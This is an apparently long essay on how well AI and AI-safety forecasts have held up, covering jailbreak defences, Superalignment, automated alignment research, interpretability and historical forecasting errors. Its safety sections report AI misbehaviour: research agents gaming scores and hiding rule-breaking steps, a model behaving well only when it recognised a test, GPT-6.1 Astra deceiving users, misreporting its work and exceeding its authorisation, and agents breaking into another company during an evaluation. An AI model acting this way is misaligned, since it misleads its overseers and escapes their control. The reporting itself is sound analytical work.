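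Companies have made attacks harder, however. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that filters on a model's inputs and outputs had cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. When it invited the public to try, four people got through all eight levels of the test. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that the time its experts needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This is real progress for deterring casual misuse, but it falls well short of what people hoped for in 2015. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has separate tests for jailbreaks and for prompt injection.

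### Superalignment

OpenAI set the best-known deadline in AI safety. On July 5, 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", where alignment means getting AI systems, in this case ones much smarter than people, to follow human intent. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

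The existing alignment method was to have people judge a model's answers and to train the model on their judgements. OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer tell whether the answers were good. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, which would then solve the rest of the problem. To check its methods, the team planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether its tests caught them.

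The announcement also included a resolution criterion in a footnote. The team would have to persuade other machine learning and AI safety researchers that it had succeeded. Most safety goals have no such criterion, but the footnote did not say how many researchers had to agree, and they disagree about most of the relevant questions. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. The goal was more a commitment than a forecast, like Urmson's promise about his son's driving licence.

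The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised 20%.

The deadline is July 2027, so the forecast is unresolved. Nobody has yet convinced the wider field that the problem is solved. If the deadline passes without a solution, that will be weak evidence about the problem's difficulty, because the planned effort stopped after ten of its forty-eight months. An error factor reflects misjudgments of both the amount of work and its pace, and here the pace clearly changed.

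### Automated alignment researchers

Other groups have continued the first step of that plan. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI, and in August 2026 a team with two members at Anthropic published one of the first large tests of the idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

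Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to two days. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

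If a method raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, it closed 0.75 of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one of them. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

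For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, their methods did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours per idea. The 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the human method and cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero. Starting the agents from a human idea did not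 help them.

The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. They could test an idea and revise it, which the humans could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

A more important limit is that the team picked problems that already had public benchmarks. It contrasted them with problems such as supervising work that people cannot judge, the kind OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to address. The history of robustness gives some reason for caution even about the measurable faults. The jailbreak benchmarks used three fixed types of attack, and many earlier defences did well against fixed attacks until somebody designed a new one. The unseen benchmark and the simulated conversations partly address this worry, but they are not equivalent to a week of attacks by an expert.

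Some agents also cheated. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded about 38 (2.4%). In some of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it hid a step that broke the rules, such as training on benchmark data. The researchers caught these cases because the rules were clear and they could read the code. An agent working on a problem without a clear measure of success would be harder to check.

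Still, the study is good evidence that cheap, automated work can quickly fix some alignment faults once someone has built several good tests for them. It cannot count as an early goal because there is no dated forecast to compare it with.

### Interpretability

Tests of behaviour can miss faults that appear only in unusual situations. *Interpretability* research tries to find out what is happening inside the network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it would become a dependable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI.

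Amodei based his optimism on recent progress. A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts and is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers had found that a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, could break the model's activity down into a sum of a few recognisable concepts. Anthropic had extracted more than 30 million concepts from a medium-sized model, which would be about 3% at most if, as Amodei thought possible, even a small model contains a billion or more. His colleagues had also traced some chains of reasoning. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept "Dallas" activated "Texas", which then helped to activate "Austin".

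Neither date has a resolution criterion. Nobody has a full list of a model's problems against which to measure "most model problems", and "by 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is only weeks away, or before it ends, which is a year away. Both of Amodei's forecasts are unresolved. He also worried that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before the scan he was betting on.

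Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, became less optimistic in the same year. Wiblin interviewed him and summarised his view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious version of interpretability. Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. That December, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks.

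Much of the team's disappointment was with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent most of 2024 working on. The reconstructed activity never quite matched the original, and the error showed no sign of going away. The team had also predicted that a classifier built on the extracted concepts would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Other obstacles apply to any method. If researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate and hide what the missing part did. Modern systems also work through long chains of text and tool use, so explaining a single step covers less and less of what they do.

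*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where partial understanding was enough, though it does not call the old goal impossible. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers compared its internal activity on a pair of contrasting prompts, used the difference to estimate a direction that represented being tested, and subtracted that direction while the model worked. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025) concluded in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a very simple tool had worked better than the complex ones. He also told 80,000 Hours that he has become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

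Amodei and Nanda therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Amodei's 2027 goal is to detect problems, which may not require a complete account of the network, and the Sonnet case is a small step towards that goal. But the goal also requires detection to be reliable. The correction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% may have been too low, and nobody had a true figure to compare it with. Complete reverse-engineering looks much harder than its supporters had hoped, though it never had a public deadline.

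### Learning what people value

The strongest case that a safety problem proved easier than expected concerns human values. In October 2023, Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected two separate difficulties: specifying human values precisely enough for a machine to use, and then making the machine care about them.

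The institute's older writing contains many warnings about the first difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and does so by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares described a scene from the film *Fantasia* as "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

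Barnett thought GPT-4 had made much of that task easy. It usually judges whether an outcome is good or bad about as sensibly as an average person, and it answers in plain words that a programmer could feed into another system. It also tends to do what users mean, even when their literal words would allow something silly. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He concluded that one of two expected obstacles had turned out smaller than MIRI's writers had said, and that they should become somewhat more optimistic.

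Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. His argument had always been about getting values into a machine's preferences, which he considered a different task from getting them into its predictions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work at all. Barnett responded that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. He had written about specifying values in a usable form, and had explicitly agreed that nobody at MIRI doubted a superintelligence would understand them.

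Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI with Yudkowsky, conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Someone who believed that would have expected no help from language-using AI until it was nearly too late. Language ability came earlier in the sequence than they expected, though no one had named a year.

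How much this helps with alignment was the real disagreement, and the commenters made some good arguments on both sides:

- One objected that a programmer could always have telephoned a stranger to ask what is good, and that this would not have solved alignment. Another replied that a stranger is slower than the machine and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the machine and share its knowledge.
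- A third pointed out that as a model learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier to specify, including the bad ones. What matters is whether training is more likely to find the intended goal than some other goal that produces the same behaviour during training. Better knowledge of human values doesn't settle that.
- Vojta Kovařík, who sided with MIRI, said one thing that would change his mind was a model that resisted jailbreaks without extra filters. By that test, the failures of robustness are also evidence that models do not hold their values firmly.

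Barnett seems right that specifying values in ordinary language proved easier than the older parables suggested. MIRI's texts also support Yudkowsky's claim that he always expected a further difficulty, and GPT-4 could not show whether that difficulty was large. The goal had no predicted date and the two sides disagree about what it was, so it counts as met early only if one accepts Barnett's reading.

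### GPT-6.1 Astra

Newer models act for hours on a user's behalf, so there are more chances to see whether they respect limits they appear to understand. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* called the model, released in September 2026, the company's most aligned yet. OpenAI built a new test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

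On September 28, less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Training the model to persist may also have made it more willing to exceed its authorisation, but OpenAI has not shown this.

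The reversal shows that a single score can mislead. A model that never misbehaves on one test may still misbehave on others, and even zero failures in a hundred trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The reversal also shows that the next round of training may undo a gain made in one version. Computer chess programs rarely got worse from one year to the next, but forecasters who extend a trend in alignment scores cannot assume that progress will be as steady.

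GPT-6.1's faults fit MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it better than they fit older parables such as Mickey's broom. When a model misreports its own work, it is probably not because it misunderstands what users want from a report. But skipping a permission check on a hard task is very different from pursuing the hidden, long-term aims that worry Yudkowsky most.

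OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after it had shelved GPT-6.1. The short delay may mean that the faults were fairly easy to reduce to a level OpenAI would accept, though OpenAI sets that level itself. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems, and it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction limits the harm a misaligned model can do during training but does not make the model better aligned.

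### How few estimates can be scored

| Goal | Stated or begun | Deadline | Test of success | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that withstand deliberate attack | 2013 | none | none agreed | Unsolved; harder than early results suggested |
| 70.4% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images | August 2021 | June 2022 | benchmark score | Late, by a factor of about 1.7 |
| Core technical problems of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 | convincing the research community | Unresolved |
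| Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | none | Unresolved |
| An "MRI for AI" | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | none | Unresolved |
| Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks | 2010s | none | none | Unsolved; Google DeepMind's team has changed course |
| Specifying human values in a usable form | 2000s | none | disputed | Arguably easier than expected, but undated |

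Four of the seven goals had a deadline. Only the CIFAR-10 forecast had both a deadline that has passed and an unambiguous test, and it covered ten months of progress on small images. One case cannot show whether safety researchers usually underestimate or overestimate difficulty, or by how much. It would also be wrong to cite the three unresolved goals as evidence that safety is on schedule, or to call the undated goals late because they are old.

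The sample is also skewed. Both Superalignment and Amodei's 2027 goal came from companies that were recruiting researchers, and an exciting deadline helps attract them. People who expected a problem to take fifty years had less reason to announce a date, as with the early forecasts of human-level AI. Problems that were solved quickly may also be missing from the record, because researchers come to see them as ordinary engineering rather than safety problems.

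Better estimates would not be hard to write. Anthropic has run an exercise in which one team hid a fault in a model and several others tried to find it, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. A company could commit to repeating this with a hundred hidden faults, and forecast what share its tools would find by a given date and how often they would raise a false alarm. Anyone could score such a forecast, though it would cover only the kinds of fault that people know how to plant.

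## What separates the late goals from the early ones

So far, only one forecast from safety research can be scored, so most of the evidence about why goals come late or early has to come from the rest of AI. The table compares ten goals, and each row describes the situation when people made the forecasts named in its first column.

| Goal and forecasts | Direction of error | Could a computer score success? | Was a method already improving with more data or computing power? | Did the goal need reliability in uncontrolled conditions? | Were the forecasters the builders? |
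|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, 1959–1970 | Late | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Computer vision, 1966 | Late | Not at the time | No | Partly | Yes |
| Machine translation, 1954 | Late | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Chess championship, 1957 | Late | Yes | Not yet shown | No | Yes |
| Self-driving cars, 2012–2019 | Late, apart from Brin's ten-year forecast on the narrow definition | Partly | Yes, for recognising objects | Yes | Yes |
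| Beating the best Go players, 2014 | Early | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Protein structure, before 2018 | Early, mostly according to later recollections | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly not |
| Competition mathematics, 2021 | Early | Yes | Slowly | No | No |
| Angry Birds, 2016 | Late | Yes | No | No | Mostly not |
| Accuracy on attacked images, 2021 | Late | Yes, against known attacks | Slowly | Partly, since an attacker chooses the input | No |

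Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, self-driving counts as partly scored because a computer can log every crash but serious crashes are rare.

A feature that makes a problem hard can explain a wrong forecast only if forecasters overlooked or misjudged it, because a forecaster who knows about it can give a later date.

### Automatic scoring

A computer could score the results for all three early goals. AlphaGo played millions of games against itself, and each ended with a winner, so the program could learn from the result without a human judge. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggested that a lack of such feedback may be what limits machine reasoning in other fields. His essay in AI as Normal Technology, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, gives the example of law, where a program cannot write millions of arguments and learn at once which ones are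 good.

Three of the late goals had automatic scoring too. Every chess game has a clear result, but Simon's forecast was still off by a factor of 4.

Angry Birds is a more surprising case. The player fires birds from a slingshot to knock down structures and destroy the pigs inside, and the game counts the points. Since 2012, researchers have held a yearly contest to build a program that plays new levels at least as well as the best people. According to *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, the programs receive only screenshots and have no access to the game's physics. A chess program can compute exactly what position each move will produce, but an Angry Birds program has to predict how a tower will fall. It also has a potentially infinite choice of shots, according to *AIBIRDS*, a description of the contest. The score shows how well the chosen shot worked, but not how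 well other shots would have worked.

According to the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022), no deep-learning program had reached the contest's semi-finals by the end of 2022, and even the best programs of other kinds played well below the level of good human players. General-purpose models did not do much better at first. In the tests in *DeepPHY* (2025), the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 65% for non-expert humans. Newer models may have closed the gap. If no program had met the goal by August 2025, when the paper came out, the goal was by then several years overdue by the 2016 survey's forecast.

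A score for adversarial robustness covers only the attacks in the test, and an attacker can invent a new one. Ordinary benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Mitchell (2021) points out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that machines had outscored humans on leading tests of reading comprehension, which led to headlines about computers reading better than people. But programs could often pass such tests by learning statistical shortcuts. Automatic scoring can therefore raise scores faster than it improves the ability they are meant to measure. A forecaster who overlooks this could underestimate progress on the benchmark and overestimate progress in the ability.

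### Methods that improve with more data or computing power

Go programs were already getting stronger with more computing power when Coulom said "maybe ten years" in 2014. He and most other Go programmers worked alone or in pairs, so anyone who spent far more on such a method could get further, as Google then did. The early forecasters of machine translation had no method that improved with computing power. Dostert's system, like Cyc later, could improve only if people wrote more rules, which a faster computer could not supply.

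A method can also have this property for decades before anyone can tell. Narayanan notes in AI as Normal Technology that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s. Object recognition improved dramatically only around 2012, after people began running neural networks on graphics processors. A forecaster in 1990 looking for a quickly improving method would have missed deep learning.

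Competition mathematics does not fit this explanation well. Larger models had barely raised scores on MATH, and the jump came from Minerva's new methods. In two other cases a method was improving, but the forecasts were still too optimistic. Neural networks were getting better at recognising objects on the road when Musk promised full autonomy in two years. Accuracy on images altered to fool a classifier had also been rising since 2017, but forecasters expected it to rise faster than it did.

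This makes sense, because forecasters can see a trend too and usually include it in their estimates. They are more likely to be surprised when the trend changes, as it did in Go and mathematics because of a rich company and a new technique.

### Tasks that feel easy

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested why some problems had proved much harder than researchers expected. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility, an observation that became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has been refining sight and movement for about a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how much work their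 brains are doing.

The paradox would explain both why the work was slow and why forecasts went wrong, because people tend to judge a task by how hard it feels. Simon claimed that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than the tenth of a second a person needs to recognise their mother. Papert's plan for the summer of 1966 allowed a few weeks to get from recognising bricks to recognising cups, a schedule that would seem natural to anyone who recognises cups without effort.

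Knowing about the paradox has not prevented similar mistakes. In 2016, decades after it became famous, researchers still expected robots to be able to fold laundry by the end of 2021. Mitchell also quotes a rule of thumb that Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, gave that year: AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either immediately or in the near future. Ng's rule implies that perception is easy to automate, contrary to Moravec's paradox.

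Chess is a problem for this explanation, because it feels hard to people and still came late. Translation also fits poorly. Mitchell lists it among the tasks that proved relatively easy for machines, but fluent general translation arrived 62 years after Dostert's forecast. In mid-2021, she put holding a conversation among the hardest challenges, about a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

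Narayanan's objection is more basic. He argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that the choice of examples produces the pattern. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of four groups:

- easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe
- hard for both, such as predicting share prices
- easy for people but hard for machines, such as playing football
- hard for people but easy for machines, such as searching the web.

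Across all 400 tasks, how hard a task is for people does not predict how hard it is for machines. But AI researchers rarely discuss the tasks that are easy for both, which are trivial, or the tasks that are hard for both, where there is little progress to report. In the remaining 200, every task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox cannot predict which problems will be hard for AI. The 2016 survey slightly supports the paradox, since robotics progressed more slowly than researchers expected. But game playing also progressed more slowly than they expected, which the paradox would not have predicted.

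### Mistaking a first step for progress towards the whole

Several forecasts for the late goals followed an impressive demonstration. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". One of its examples was the geometry program that IBM finished in 1959. The program's author, Herbert Gelernter, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. By 1965, Dreyfus called this forecast totally discredited. He also described the chess program that Simon and his colleagues announced in 1958, which lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

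Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's explanation of how this had happened in machine translation. In the first year, researchers solved a large number of problems fairly easily, and many came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems first, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the *first-step fallacy*. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

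The explanation fits translation, vision and driving well. In each case the early success took place under controlled conditions, such as a vocabulary of 250 words, a table of plain bricks, or a motorway trip with two researchers working the pedals, but the goal required a machine to work in uncontrolled conditions. All five goals in the table that needed at least some reliability in such conditions came late.

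However, some first steps do lead to the goal. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that nine years of work on chess seemed only to have let machines play badly on a full-sized board instead of a smaller one. Deep Blue eventually won with the same basic approach, searching through a tree of possible moves, although it was far faster and used much more chess knowledge. AlphaFold's partial success in 2018 was also a true first step, and AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins two years later.

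One way to tell the cases apart in advance is to ask whether the remaining work resembles the work already done. A chess program that beats amateurs faces stronger opponents next, but the board and the rules stay the same. A translation program that can swap the word order in "major general" has made no progress on "The box was in the pen", which requires knowledge about toys and playpens. This test needs someone who can see what is missing, as Bar-Hillel could. It also leaves some cases open. Mitchell included GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, among the systems that people had wrongly hailed as steps towards general intelligence. Its successors can do far more, and researchers still disagree about whether the same approach leads to human-level AI.

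Dreyfus himself forecast that major progress in the harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) counts neural networks as better than people in three of the four areas that Dreyfus had called stagnant: games, translation and pattern recognition. That is generous for translation. Dreyfus was right that the programs of 1965 lacked something important, but wrong that progress required a different sort of computer, since neural networks are only loosely modelled on the brain and run on digital computers.

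### The planning fallacy

People also make over-optimistic forecasts about tasks that involve no new technology. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name *planning fallacy* to people's belief that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested it in five studies of university students.

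In the first study, the researchers asked 37 students finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, an error factor of about 1.6. The other four still had not finished two semesters later. The researchers also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met even that date.

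A second study looked at ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students took about 1.8 times as long as they had predicted. They were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their accuracy, so they were probably not trying to impress anyone. In the third study, students said their thoughts aloud while making a prediction. On average, 71% of these thoughts were about how the work would go according to plan, 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about problems that might come up.

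In the fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks. The control group expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how late they had finished similar work, but this made almost no difference to their predictions. A third group also had to describe how they might end up finishing this exercise at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

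The correction removed the bias in the third group's predictions but did not make them more accurate. Individual predictions were still wrong by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 in the control group. Some students now gave dates that were too late, and their errors cancelled out those of the students who were still too optimistic.

In the last study, other students predicted when members of the control group would finish. These observers knew each member's deadline and the member's own prediction. They also knew the member's plans, past record, or both.

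- The students doing the work predicted 5.5 days.
- The observers predicted 8.5 days.
- The work took 6.8 days.

Dividing the averages gives an error factor of about 1.2 for the students doing the work and 0.8 for the observers, so the errors were nearly equal and opposite. The observers were no more accurate, missing by 2.7 days on average compared with 1.8 for those doing the work, though a gap of that size could have been due to chance.

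Later researchers have found the same optimism in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*. But even the largest of the students' factors, 1.8, is much smaller than Simon's 4. If the planning fallacy made his forecast too short by a factor of 1.8, something else must account for a further factor of about 2.2. Big construction projects can miss by more than students do. The Sydney Opera House, planned in 1957 to open in early 1963, took nearly three times as long as planned and opened in 1973. Still, people had put up buildings and finished theses before, whereas in 1957 nobody knew how to build a machine that could beat the world chess champion.

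### Builders and onlookers

The difference between the doers and the observers suggests a simple explanation of the AI record, that builders expect success too soon and onlookers expect it too late. The table gives this some support. All four goals whose forecasters were clearly builders were reached later than predicted. Paid outside forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, and the astrophysicist Piet Hut, an onlooker, expected Go to take a hundred years.

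Several builders, however, expected progress to be slower than it was. Coulom had written one of the best Go programs, and his ten-year estimate was more than five times too long. Ken Thompson, who had built a leading chess machine, predicted a computer champion fourteen years later than one appeared. Researchers also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, although the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were further from the work than the experts, underestimated it more.

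Outside observers have also been too optimistic. Mitchell quotes The Guardian, which predicted in a 2015 headline that readers would ride permanently in the back seat from 2020, and Business Insider, which forecast in 2016 that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by then. Reporters get much of their information from companies, so they may partly have been repeating the companies' own forecasts.

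The argument between Dreyfus and Papert shows that a person's role can be a poor guide to whether their predictions are right. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues classed Dreyfus's 1965 critique as the judgement of a non-expert, but it was right about the programs of its time. Papert reported in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus later argued a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert mocked the claim, and robot arms have since played table tennis against people. Papert, who built AI systems, was right about the arm even though he had badly underestimated the difficulty of vision two years earlier.

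Claude Shannon, who was both a theorist and a builder of machines, is just as hard to classify. His caution about translation looks wise today, but Mitchell also quotes a 1961 statement in which he confidently expected a robot close to those of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. If no robot fits that description yet, the goal has already taken more than four times as long as he predicted.

A better distinction may be whether people were forecasting their own project. The students in the experiments had a plan and imagined it working. So did Papert, Dostert, Lenat and Musk, and all four were too optimistic. Coulom and Thompson were predicting when anybody's program would succeed, so they had no plan of their own to believe in. Brin's ten-year forecast is an exception under the narrow definition of a self-driving car, because it was about his own company's project and was slightly too cautious.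 The distinction also doesn't explain Angry Birds or attacked images, where people with no project of their own were too optimistic.

Even when people forecast their own projects, it is hard to tell sincere optimism from salesmanship. Buehler and colleagues note that backers of large construction schemes may deliberately give low estimates to win approval. Musk was selling cars and Dostert wanted funding. Bold forecasts are also more likely to be published and remembered. The student experiments show that people can be this optimistic without such a motive, but they don't show that these forecasters were sincere.

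### How much ten cases can show

The people who proposed these explanations mostly knew how the goals had turned out, which makes it easy to find a feature that fits the outcomes. A fairer test would use the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, because researchers chose them before anyone knew the results. Someone who had not seen the results could record the features of each task, and someone else could then compare those features with the forecast errors.

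With only ten cases, a feature can also match the early goals by luck. The three goals that came early are all among the five that did not need reliability in uncontrolled conditions. If chance alone had decided which three came early, this would happen 1 time in 12, or about 8% of the time. All three also had automatic scoring, but so did six of the ten goals overall, so the chance of that match is 1 in 6. Testing four unrelated features, each with a 1-in-12 chance of matching this well by luck, gives about a 29% chance of finding at least one match.

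The features are also related. All four goals without full automatic scoring also needed at least some reliability in uncontrolled conditions, partly because nobody can write a test that covers every street a car may drive down or every sentence a person may write. Three of the four goals forecast by builders, all except chess, needed such reliability too. The table therefore cannot show whether those goals were late because success was hard to score, because the world was unpredictable, or because the forecasters were describing their own plans. Adversarial robustness is the only goal in the table that had automatic scoring and still had to work in conditions its builders did not control. It came late, but the evidence is a single ten-month forecast about small images.

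## Which pattern should inform expectations about AI safety

Ten hand-picked goals can't settle whether forecasts about AI safety will prove too optimistic or too pessimistic. People who plan safety work still have to assume one or the other, and they disagree about which past goals to learn from. The choice matters most when researchers must solve a safety problem before someone builds the system that makes it dangerous, because the outcome then depends on forecasts of both when the problem will be solved and when the system will be built, and both can be wrong.

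### When both forecasts are wrong

Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers expect to reach a safety goal in 5 years and expect a dangerous capability to arrive in 10.

| Safety goal takes | Capability takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, as predicted | 10 years, as predicted | Safety is 5 years ahead |
| Twice as long (10 years) | Twice as long (20 years) | Safety is 10 years ahead |
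| Half as long (2.5 years) | Half as long (5 years) | Safety is 2.5 years ahead |
| Twice as long (10 years) | Half as long (5 years) | Safety is 5 years too late |

Safety comes first as long as its error factor is less than twice the capability's. An error that affects both forecasts equally doesn't change the order. If the 1960s show that everything in AI takes longer than expected, that is, if anything, a reason to worry less, because doubling both times also doubles the margin between them. Greater worry requires a reason to expect safety in particular to be delayed more than the capability.

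### Expecting safety to come late

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that safety researchers may get only one attempt. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he describes young scientists and entrepreneurs who optimistically take on a hard problem, ignore older colleagues' warnings, fail, and become "cynical old veterans" themselves. He quotes the Dartmouth proposal as an example from a field too new to have veterans. Such failures usually do little harm, because people learn from them and try again. Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure with a powerful enough AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

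He therefore advises people to adopt the veteran's view now, and his reasoning is sound. If someone estimates that a problem will take five years, but is confident that a year of failed attempts will raise the estimate to fifteen, their estimate should already be higher than five.

Yudkowsky thinks scientists could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from a century in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He uses an example from neural networks to show that a simple solution can take decades to find. For decades, most networks used an S-shaped function called a sigmoid, which passes training signals badly through many layers. The function max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better.

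An error factor of 4 applies only if people can keep trying until they succeed, as chess programmers did. If each attempt at a problem independently has a 25% chance of working, eight attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. People who can retry would probably solve such a problem eventually, even if late, but they would fail 75% of the time if they had only one attempt.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, makes a more moderate case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models fairly well aligned, but argues that researchers have not yet met the hard parts of the problem, such as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. People can still read what a model did, see what went wrong and correct it, but they will no longer be able to do this once the work is too complex for them to judge.

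The other hard part is making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the probability that each of three kinds of training would cause a catastrophe by failing to ensure this.

| Kind of training | Probability in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
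| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
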